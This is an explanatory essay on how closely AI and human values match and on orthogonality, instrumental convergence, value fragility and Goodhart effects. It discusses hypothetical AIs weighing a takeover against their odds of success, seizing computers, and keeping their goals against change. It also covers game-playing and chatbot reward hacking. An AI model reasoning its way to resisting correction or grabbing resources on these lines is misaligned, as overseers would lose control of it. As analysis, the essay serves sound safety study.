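# How similar the values of humans, AI systems and other optimisers are, and whether what people value in humanity will survive the growth of AI

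## What does it mean for two optimisers to have similar values, and what might be lost?

Writers on AI use "optimiser" for any system that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. People and AI systems are optimisers, and so, in a looser sense, are firms, states and natural selection. As AI systems do more of the steering, it matters how closely their aims match human ones, and how much people would lose by their own standards if the match were poor. A related worry is that consciousness, love, play and art might fade because they give no competitive advantage, even if nobody set out to remove them. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all contributed to this debate, and much of its vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given preferences should choose.

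### Optimisers and what they want

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes optimisation as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. If someone jumbled the parts of a car at random, the result would almost certainly not travel at all. An optimiser's power lies in producing things, like the car, that random assembly would be very unlikely to produce. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so after it is disturbed. For example, if a vandal pulls down a wall on a building site at night, the builders put it back in the morning. Flint's definition also covers a tree growing upwards and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Neither wants anything, so a comparison of values needs the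 narrower class of optimisers that rank outcomes.

A utility function is the usual way to write such a ranking down: a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose someone scores a curry at 3, a pizza at 2 and no dinner at 0. The sizes of the numbers start to matter once there is risk, because the agent then picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

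$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

which weights the utility of each outcome $o$ by its probability. A certain pizza (2) beats an even chance of curry or nothing (1.5). As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, the theoretical case for this way of modelling preferences rests on coherence theorems. These show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as an expected-utility maximiser would.

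Real people break the axioms, and Yudkowsky says that neither humans nor evolution have consistent utility functions. He means "optimiser" as an approximation, and researchers have tried to measure how well it fits a given system. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. On this view, a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its turns by assuming it is maximising cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such a score describes the fit between a model and a system, not an objective fact about the system. Even someone who doubts their full conclusion can accept that behaviour in a limited setting is compatible with many different utility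 functions. The mouse, for example, might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger.

An agent values some things intrinsically, for their own sake, and others only instrumentally, as means to something else. Someone saving up for a concert values the music intrinsically and the money instrumentally, so if a friend gives her a ticket, she no longer needs to save for one. But something that began as a means can come to be valued for its own sake. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human boredom arose this way, because trying new things helped our ancestors reproduce and evolution left their descendants wanting novelty for its own sake.

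What people want now can also differ from what they would want if they thought harder. A woman who supports a new bypass may change her mind on learning that it will drain the marsh where she walks. Her values on reflection are those she would hold after learning more, thinking longer and settling her inner conflicts. There is no agreed procedure for this reflection, and different procedures might lead her to different values. Philosophers use the idea anyway, because otherwise they would have to treat every misinformed preference as settling what she values.

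### Firms, markets and natural selection

Natural selection is an optimiser only in a loose sense. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) explains the standard view that Darwinism rules out a goal for the evolutionary process, although the organisms it produces do behave in goal-directed ways. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose account Okasha reviews, proposed that a goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and adjusts internally when something disturbs it. The human body does both when it regulates the water content of the blood. Natural selection only makes good replicators more common over generations, so designs that replicate well accumulate.

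The things an optimisation process produces also do not aim at what the process selects for. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, but very few men do this.

Markets raise the same issue. The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximise profit and treating the economy as a selection mechanism like biological evolution. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, explain that, on this view, real firms cannot act as rational profit maximisers, but economists can model them as if they did because the firms that best fit their environment survive. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, shows that Alchian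 rejected the stronger claim that selection turns firms into profit maximisers. Kay attributes that claim, which economists often call "the Alchian thesis", to Milton Friedman.

A market is an optimiser only in the sense that its outcomes tend in a particular direction, whether or not anyone in it wants them to. A single firm or state comes closer to having aims, but its members have conflicting aims. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha thinks that organisms, more than genes or groups, have the unity of purpose that makes it appropriate to describe them as agents with goals.

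### Three meanings of "similar values"

In the loosest sense, two agents have similar values if they make the same choices among the options they meet from day to day. In a stricter sense, their utility functions must be close across every possible outcome, including outcomes that neither agent has ever faced. (The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so the comparison needs a common scale, such as one that sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1.) A third measure of similarity is how good the world would be for one agent if the other got everything it wanted. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the outcomes that A and B like best, then on that scale $U_A(x_B)/U_A(x_A)$ is the share of A's best possible score that A keeps when B gets its way.

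These can come apart badly. Suppose that Ada and Ben rate evenings out. Ben cares only about pleasure. Ada multiplies pleasure by variety.

| Outcome | Pleasure | Variety | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dinner with friends | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Street festival | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Ada's ideal future | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Ben's ideal future | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

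On ordinary evenings pleasure and variety rise together, so Ada and Ben never disagree about where to go. A friend who watched them for years might well conclude that they had the same values. Suppose Ben then gets to design a whole future, with 100 points to divide between pleasure and variety. He puts all 100 into pleasure and repeats the single best evening for ever, which is worth nothing by Ada's standards.

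On the common scale from 0 to 1, Ada's and Ben's utilities for the three ordinary evenings never differ by more than 0.03. In Ben's ideal future they differ by 1, the maximum, because his utility is 1 and hers is 0. Ben loses less in Ada's ideal future, where his utility is 0.5.

Ben's future scores zero for Ada because she multiplies the two scores, so no amount of pleasure makes up for zero variety. If she added them instead, Ben's future would give her 100 points, the most that any future could. Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised hard for slightly different values would be worth little by one's own. A central question in the dispute over this claim is whether human values behave more like the product or the sum.

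Two agents can disagree on ordinary choices without having very different values. Two parents may argue every week about schools and bedtimes while wanting the same future for their child. Agents can also be rivals because they want the same thing. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice in a maze with one piece of cheese. In the cooperative version both benefit whichever mouse finds it, while in the competitive version each wants to get there first. Both mice "want the cheese" in each version, but only the cooperative pair would be content with each other's ideal outcome. A comparison of values therefore has to include whom each aim is meant to benefit.

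### What people hope will survive

Bostrom's list of valued features is the closest to everyday life. He suggests that much of the meaning of human life comes from enjoying certain things for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship, parenting, food and scientific discovery.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky identifies what might be lost by imagining minds that share almost all of human value but lack one piece. A mind with no dislike of repetition replays one perfected experience forever. Another cares about feelings but not about whether they correspond to anything real, so it enjoys the sense of having helped a friend without helping anybody. A third places no value on subjective experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible. The missing pieces are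 novelty, contact with reality and consciousness. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he warns that trying to make a shortlist of values is foolish, but he still offers one: sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written on whether good values can survive competition, lists consciousness, pleasure, beauty and leisure among the things that might be lost. He also includes more moral items, such as concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on what is good. A world could be full of the games and dancing Bostrom describes and still neglect the weak.

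All three give consciousness a central place. Bostrom treats it as nearly a precondition for the rest. He pictures an enormously wealthy and complex society that contains no being whose welfare matters, and calls it in a sense uninhabited. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so machines replacing humans would not by itself be the catastrophe he fears. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings that look and live nothing like us, provided that their values descend from ours.

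Whether novelty needs protection is more contested. Some critics think it doesn't, because any system that does science or builds spaceships has to explore, so any competent system will have something like boredom. Yudkowsky replies that most optimisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. They would be like a mining company that surveys several hills and then digs in the best one, rather than a hiker who wants a new hill because it is new. Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument about novelty for its own sake, although in a world that kept changing, exploration would stay useful for longer than he suggests.

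People also disagree about how long the list should be. Bostrom would drop some things that humans spend a great deal on. He thinks humour, music and poetry plausibly make life better in themselves, but doubts that fashion contests or the macho posturing that leads to gang violence do. People who care mainly about preventing suffering have less to fear than others from an empty future, such as the stock example in this literature of a universe that an AI has filled with paperclips, because it would contain no pain, even though it would also contain no joy.

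### Work, direction and the things protected

People could lose their economic role without losing any of these features. Carlsmith explains how by separating labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values protect. In his example, a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what it protects. In the present economy, one person often fills all three roles, working for her own ends and largely for her own welfare, but the roles don't have to be combined.

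Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work in the limit of technological possibility. He is unconvinced by the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, because it assumes that humans will still be able to pay them. Human values might still be competitive, since each person could have an AI assistant that earns, bargains and if necessary fights on her behalf, then gives her the proceeds to spend on whatever she values.

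Carlsmith finds this picture strange and open to many objections. One weak point is the employer's hold over the guard. A parent can dismiss a bad guard because she has money and courts that will take her side. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and states now serve human preferences fairly well, though far from perfectly, and that even this would no longer be guaranteed if AI gradually displaced people from them. If this is right, people may find it hard to keep directing these systems while AIs do the work, because their influence comes partly from taking part.

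The valued features could disappear by two routes. In an AI takeover, systems with other aims gain decisive control of the future, and love or art vanishes because it doesn't serve those aims. Competition could also erode the valued features without any seizure of power, as those who give up features that hold them back, such as leisure or concern for the weak, outgrow those who keep them, until little of either remains. Bostrom borrows the contrast between a bang and a whimper, and his own scenarios are whimpers, in which life goes on becoming more complex while the beings worth caring about lose out. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow loss, and they suggest that where existing institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanism behind two versions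 of the gradual story, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues. The two routes call for different remedies. Giving AI systems the aims that their owners intend would do a great deal to prevent a takeover, but owners who must compete with one another could still find that they had to give up leisure, or kindness to the weak, to keep up.

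## Does greater intelligence lead agents to the same goals?

If intelligence alone led agents to good values, an AI takeover would be much less frightening, because any system clever enough to take control would also be good enough to use it well. Many people who worry about AI start by denying that intelligence has this effect. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave their position its usual name, the orthogonality thesis, and its usual wording: "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can apply to any goal. He imagines one AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that wants to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

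### Possible minds and likely minds

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds a more important limit in a footnote, which is that his thesis is about which minds are logically possible and doesn't address how hard it would be to build a superintelligence with any particular goal.

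The thesis therefore doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would probably have strange goals. Any string of letters could fill a book, but libraries hold very few random strings, because authors write books on purpose and publishers choose among them. To predict what AI systems will want, we need to know how developers make them. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that an AI trained for some task seems more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire. Bostrom's separate reason for pessimism is that a goal like calculating pi is simpler than human values and so probably easier to build in. But he was writing in 2012, when it was natural to imagine programmers specifying an AI's goals by hand. This reason is weaker for systems that learn from human data.

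In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung looks for evidence in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to score well on a reward function that its designers choose. They can choose almost any reward function and still get a skilled system. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever, which nobody wanted. If we treat the reward function as the final goal and skill at collecting reward as intelligence, then goals and intelligence vary independently in these programs. Dung leaves open whether the same would hold for a system that could do a wide range of difficult things in the real world, since perhaps only some reward functions could teach a system that much. The argument also assumes that a system comes to want whatever its designers reward.

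### The argument from moral truth

Some people hope that greater intelligence will lead agents to the same moral goals. They think there are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and that a mind far better than ours at finding things out would discover these truths and want to act on them. Dung traces this version of the argument to a 2018 work by the mathematician Olle Häggström.

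The argument needs both moral realism, the belief in such truths, and moral internalism, the belief that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65 per cent of the specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. The argument therefore depends on a combination of views that only a minority of these specialists hold, although a survey can't settle whether those views are correct.

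A superior intelligence also might not find the moral truths, if there are any. Skill at prediction helps a mind discover things that affect what it observes, and moral truths may not affect that. If a superintelligence did find them, people might not like them. Dung mentions the possibility that human extinction is morally good. A milder possibility is that only pleasure matters, in which case a perfectly moral AI would build something like Ben's future, with one excellent evening repeated for ever.

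The last step, from knowing what is right to caring about it, is the weakest. A professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers on our duties to strangers, give her friends wise advice, and feel no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and psychopaths may be real examples. A strict internalist will say that the professor doesn't really judge that she ought to help strangers, because a sincere judgement would move her. But the internalist doesn't deny that somebody could write those papers and behave that way. Dung points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't guarantee how anyone will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

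Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. This is his answer to those who might object that a mind unable to make sincere moral judgements is missing something, while a superintelligence by definition would be missing nothing. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pleasures and pains, except for any that will happen on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, which is the ability that would make an AI powerful.

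Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI may be neither. Other desires can also outweigh the motivation. Plenty of people sincerely think they should give more to charity and feel some desire to do so, but spend the money on themselves. For the argument from moral truth to work, moral knowledge would have to motivate every possible mind, and do so strongly enough to outweigh whatever else that mind wanted.

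### Would a clever agent rethink its goals?

People sometimes give up a goal because they come to think it worthless, and this can happen whether or not moral realism is true. Müller and Cannon (2021) build an objection on this in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a much higher level. The premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals that somebody has supplied. If the two premises are about different things, the conclusion doesn't follow.

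Müller and Cannon then try each sense in both places. A general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals, since humans can. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might one day ask herself why she was doing it, and stop. A purely instrumental intelligence has no such doubts, but it may also be harmless. AlphaZero plays board games far better than any human and knows nothing about the world beyond the board, so it is hard to see how it would start to threaten anyone. (They accept that such systems could do a lot of damage if people designed or used them badly.)

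Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal but would rarely change it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for deciding which goal is better is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see beyond its narrow goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than simply to make paperclips.

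The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero. A system could use a broad understanding of the world to serve one narrow goal. Müller and Cannon themselves describe a Go-playing AI that works out it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. That AI would need to know a great deal about banks and people, but it could still care only about Go.

Häggström seems right about an agent with a single clear goal, but people don't have one, and AI systems may not either. Bostrom suggests that humans let their values drift partly because they don't know precisely what their values are, and that some people change their goals to make them less inconsistent. An AI with half-formed and conflicting goals would have a similar reason to reflect, and we can't predict from Häggström's argument which goals it would end up with. Its goals might not even become consistent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments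 to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with the oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular. Reflection of this sort could lead two similar agents to quite different goals, and whether it would make people's values more alike is also uncertain.

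### Different ends, same means

Agents with completely different final goals may still want many of the same things as means to those goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some means are useful for such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. For example, an agent that wants to calculate pi can calculate more of it if it survives and if nobody changes its goal, since it would stop calculating if it stopped caring about pi. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help.

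Bostrom thinks that even an agent with a modest goal could want a lot of resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then use more resources to check that it had counted correctly. Each new check would be worth less than the one before, but if the agent had nothing better to do and checking had no downside, it would keep going.

None of this brings the agents' final goals closer together, and it can create conflict between agents who would otherwise have got on well. Grace describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, because everything could be a red cube. But painting and cutting both take energy. Suppose there are 100 blocks, and painting a block takes one unit of energy and cutting it into a cube takes another. With 200 units, both people can have everything they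 want. With 120 units, if one of them finishes all 100 blocks, the other can do only 20, and every unit one gains is a unit the other loses. Two people who both wanted everything red could pool their energy.

When agents with different goals use the same means, it is also harder to tell what each one wants. Two AIs, one devoted to human flourishing and one to paperclips, might both spend years building power stations and keeping their promises to people. By the loosest standard of similarity, making the same everyday choices, they would have the same values for as long as this lasted. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates because doing so serves its goals would stop as soon as it expected another approach to serve them better.

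### How strong is the pull towards the same means?

Gallow uses a model to test whether we should expect an AI to try to survive and gather resources if we know nothing about what it wants. He imagines an agent called Sia whose utility function is drawn at random from all those she could have. Every possible world has the same average score, a world is as likely to score above that average as below it by any given amount, and her score for one world is independent of her scores for the others. Sia then does whatever has the highest expected utility.

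If Sia has a single decision to make between two acts, it turns out that she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. It makes no difference if one of the acts is seizing the power grid. With three or more acts, a small bias appears in favour of acts that leave less to chance. When Sia's scores all come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spread in her expected utility for an act $A$ is

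$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of ending up in world $W$ if she does $A$. An act with one certain result has a spread of $\sigma$. For an act with four equally likely results the spread is half that, because good and bad results tend to average out. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best on the list (and also more likely to be the worst). In an illustration with three acts, Gallow finds that Sia picks the most predictable one about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias.

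Sia is also biased towards acts that leave her with more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today and end the game, or wait and choose among four other prizes. Today's prize is her favourite of the five only one time in five, so she usually waits. She tends to protect her own desires for a similar reason. If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever of two prizes she prefers, but if she lets someone change them, she will pick according to the new desires. Keeping them therefore gives her the better of two scores, while changing them gives her only one. When all three scores come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

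Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. A preference for having more choices can even favour risking death. If Sia could either stay safe and end the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survived, she would tend to play because playing could lead to more choices. Gallow concludes that the biases he does find are real but don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

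His result undermines the prediction that an AI will probably seize resources, if that prediction assumes we know nothing about the AI's goals. It is less damaging if we know something about them. In Gallow's model, how much Sia wants a world with a million paperclips is unrelated to how much she wants a world with a million and one. Real goals usually have more of a pattern. Someone who wants paperclips generally wants more of them, so steel and electricity are useful to her in nearly every situation. Gallow thinks we need empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to have.

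The bias towards protecting one's desires is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This may be right about the bare rule that we should take the means to our ends. But Sia compares the results of keeping and changing her desires before she changes them, and she judges those results by the desires she has at that moment.

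Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, presses on a different point. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of her goals, so we need to know what "promotes" means. It is natural to say that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. More likely than what, though? Sharadin thinks the best answer is to name the alternative each time. Doing $A$ rather than $B$ promotes a goal $G$ when

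$$P(G \mid A) > P(G \mid B).$$

Almost any agent would do better to gather enormous resources than none, but agents rarely face that choice, so this isn't very alarming. Sharadin denies that almost any agent would do better to gather enormous resources than moderate ones, which would be alarming if true. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars will serve him no better than one dollar. He also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On that view, an extra dollar doesn't promote his goal, because it brings the world no closer to one in which he has his gum.

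Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips partly answers the gum example. The agent could nearly always use more resources to check its work and become slightly more certain that it had succeeded. That would be an extremely weak reason to gather more resources, and whether the agent acted on it would depend on what it had to give up to get them.

Difficulty and risk matter for bigger goals as well. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible would be better off *having* all the world's computers, but Sharadin points out that *trying to get* them may not be worthwhile, because it is harder and the failures could be worse. Suppose the AI can calculate a thousand trillion digits with the computers it has. If it seized the rest, it could calculate ten thousand trillion, but if the attempt failed, its owners would switch it off at once and it would calculate none. The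 attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent, so a weak AI would leave the computers alone, while a much stronger one with the same goal would take them. The thesis is therefore strongest for an agent with an open-ended goal and no serious rivals, the case Bostrom stresses. He admits that competition between powerful agents complicates things in ways we don't yet understand.

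All of this assumes an agent that takes every good opportunity to advance its goal, and Grace doubts that AI systems will be like that. An AI system could try to make Walmart profitable using business plans and forecasts, and never consider manipulating everyone's brains, because its designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour. Goals that end soon are also safer. A player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend her remaining minutes raising money for a better chess computer.

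### Agreement on conduct

Powerful agents might still converge on rules for dealing with one another. Bostrom notes that an agent can miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its promises. If agents could inspect one another's goals, an agent might benefit from making promise-keeping one of its own final goals and letting the others see that it had done so. Häggström gives a more extreme case, in which a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser. It offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the captive will rewrite its goal and help with the ecosystems. Otherwise it will destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maximiser accepts because the deal will result in more paperclips.

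In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom applies a similar idea to the whole universe, which may contain other very powerful agents, such as advanced civilisations or superintelligences. He calls those whose preferences and agreements carry most weight the cosmic host. Their agreements might amount to norms that newcomers would do well to follow. He suggests that humans may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build AI that would respect these norms, instead of insisting that human norms always take precedence.

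This would be convergence on conduct, and wouldn't require the agents to want the same things. They could follow the same rules because each gains from avoiding conflict. A paperclip maximiser could keep a treaty to leave our star alone and still fill its own territory with paperclips. Competition may favour cooperative agents for other reasons too, but they still wouldn't need to share values. The proposal is also very speculative, since we have no evidence that any such host exists and can only guess at its norms. These might protect weak newcomers, perhaps because every member was once weak or fears meeting something stronger. They might equally reflect the bargaining power of the agents that made them, as the deal between Häggström's two AIs does.

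## Does a small difference in values make a large difference to the outcome?

Intelligence alone doesn't give agents the same goals, so an AI that ended up running the world might have goals that are similar to human ones but not identical. The dispute over value fragility is about whether similar goals would be good enough.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that a small difference in values usually makes a large difference to the outcome. It says the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morality in detail. Yudkowsky imagines minds that each lack one piece of human values (boredom, contact with reality or consciousness), and he thinks each loss is enough to ruin everything else. He doesn't claim that every piece matters this much, only that several do.

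Some people find this parochial, and would happily leave the galaxy to strange beings with goals of their own. Yudkowsky replies that a galaxy worth leaving to them wouldn't come about by accident, because liking strangeness and other kinds of mind is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't have. If no powerful agent wants a varied universe, none will build one, and no one will be left to notice that it's missing and correct the mistake.

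That argument describes a future that nobody has optimised for human values, but it doesn't establish that such a future would be nearly worthless. The AI researcher Alex Turner suggests a reason why it would be. Even a moderately good world for humans uses land, energy and materials that agents with most other goals would do better to use for something else.

Yudkowsky gives little of the supporting argument in the essay, which he says rests on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. He also allows more leeway than his main claim suggests. In *In Praise of Boredom* he says that if an alien species had evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness, we might want to be friends with it. A mind could therefore differ from ours in thousands of ways and still make a future we would value, if it had the right few traits.

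### Any two agents

Carlsmith states the idea for any two agents, A and B. If their values on reflection differ slightly, then by default a future that A has optimised very intensely will be quite low in value for B. An AI whose values were slightly off would therefore be about as disappointed by a future that humans had optimised as we would be by one that the AI had optimised. The same would apply between two humans whose values on reflection differed. Carlsmith treats separately the question of whether agents who start with slightly different desires would still differ after reflection. Two people could start with very different desires and reach the same values on reflection, in which case this problem would not arise between them.

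How much an AI values a future under human control affects whether it would try to take over. Suppose it has no scruples about trying, and scores a successful takeover 1, a failed one 0 and a future under human control $h$. It does better by trying whenever its chance of success is above $h$. If $h$ is 0.99, because it likes the human future nearly as much as its own, it should leave us alone unless it is more than 99 per cent sure of winning. If $h$ is 0.01, a 2 per cent chance is worth taking. An AI that was practically certain to succeed would have a reason to try in either case. For an AI that powerful, the fragility of value mainly explains why we wouldn't like what it did afterwards.

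Carlsmith specifies intense optimisation because slight differences in values may not matter much without it. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In one version, extremal Goodhart, two things that go together in ordinary cases stop doing so at the extremes, as pleasure and variety did once Ben could design a whole future.

### A million outcomes

Hard optimisation doesn't always break a correlation. Suppose A and B each score a million possible outcomes. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is 0.9, and the outcomes are independent of one another. The highest of a million draws from this curve is about 4.86 on average, so that is roughly what A gets by choosing its favourite. B's expected score for any outcome is 0.9 times A's,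 which gives

$$0.9 \times 4.86 \approx 4.38.$$

B's own favourite would also have scored about 4.86 for B, so B gets 90 per cent of the best score it could have had. Only about six of the million outcomes would have scored higher for B. B would still get 90 per cent however hard A optimised, even if A chose from a billion outcomes.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why the bell curve is so forgiving. After some rescaling, we can write A's score $U$ as B's score $V$ plus an error $X$:

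$$U = V + X.$$

Under a bell curve, values get rarer very quickly as they get further from the average. Among results at least 4 standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1 in 100 are at least 5 above it. An outcome with a very high total is therefore much more likely to combine a fairly high $V$ with a fairly high $X$ than to get its whole total from one of them.

The outcome is very different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if a hundred people own a billion pounds between them, one of them probably owns most of it. One person wouldn't account for most of their combined height, because height doesn't have a heavy tail.

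Suppose the errors follow Student's $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, scaled so that the correlation between A's scores and B's is still 0.9. A's highest score among the million outcomes is now usually above 20, and nearly all of that is error. B's expected score for the same outcome drops from 4.38 to about 0.1, compared with 0 for an outcome picked at random. Someone who knew only the correlation couldn't tell which case applied.

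Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent, $X$ is heavy-tailed in a slightly strict sense, and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V].$$

In other words, if we keep only the outcomes whose total is above some threshold $t$, and keep raising the threshold, their expected value to B may rise for a while but ends up back at the average. If the error has a light enough tail and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected value rises for ever instead. The paper uses "catastrophic" to mean that B ends up no better off than if A hadn't optimised at all, which is much milder than an empty universe.

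Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of some real scoring systems. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a chatbot to score well on it. Kwa and colleagues had one reward model score 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. (The results for random strings of text were less clear.) This is mildly reassuring, but they looked at only two reward models, both small by today's standards, and they warn that future ones may have heavy-tailed errors.

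If that happened, a common safeguard might not work. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour. With heavy-tailed errors, the chatbot could incur only a tiny penalty by behaving as before nearly all the time and very occasionally producing something with an enormous score.

All of these theorems about selecting high scores assume that the error is independent of the value. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post found this implausible, and Thomas and Kwa agree that independence fails in practice. For example, smiling faces normally go with happy people. In a world with far more models of smiling faces than people, smiles would be almost no evidence of happiness, and an AI optimising for smiles would have a reason to create that world. This is extremal Goodhart, because the relation between smiles and happiness has changed. In the million-outcome models,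 the relation between score and value stays the same throughout.

### Dividing a budget

Competition for resources is a common reason such a link breaks. Suppose an optimiser has a budget of 1 to divide between two goods, $a$ and $b$, and wants only $a$. It spends everything on $a$, and how bad this is depends on how the goods combine in human value.

If human value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, the best split is half and half, which is worth about 1.41. The optimiser's choice is worth 1, or 71 per cent of the best result. If human value is $\sqrt{ab}$, half and half is again best and is worth 0.5, but the optimiser's choice is worth 0.

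The gap widens when there are more goods. Suppose there are ten, and the optimiser forgets one and divides the budget equally among the other nine. If human value is the sum of the ten square roots, 95 per cent of it survives, but if it is a product of all ten, none does. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill model the value of a future as a product of factors. In such a model, small shortfalls compound even when nothing is missing. A future that achieves 90 per cent of what is possible on each of ten factors achieves only 35 per cent overall.

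Human values presumably include both kinds. Music and good food look more like parts of a sum, since a world without music would be poorer but far from worthless. Consciousness looks more like a factor, since many people would see little value in love or beauty that nobody experienced. If so, Yudkowsky is right about consciousness, but the same reasoning wouldn't apply to everything people enjoy.

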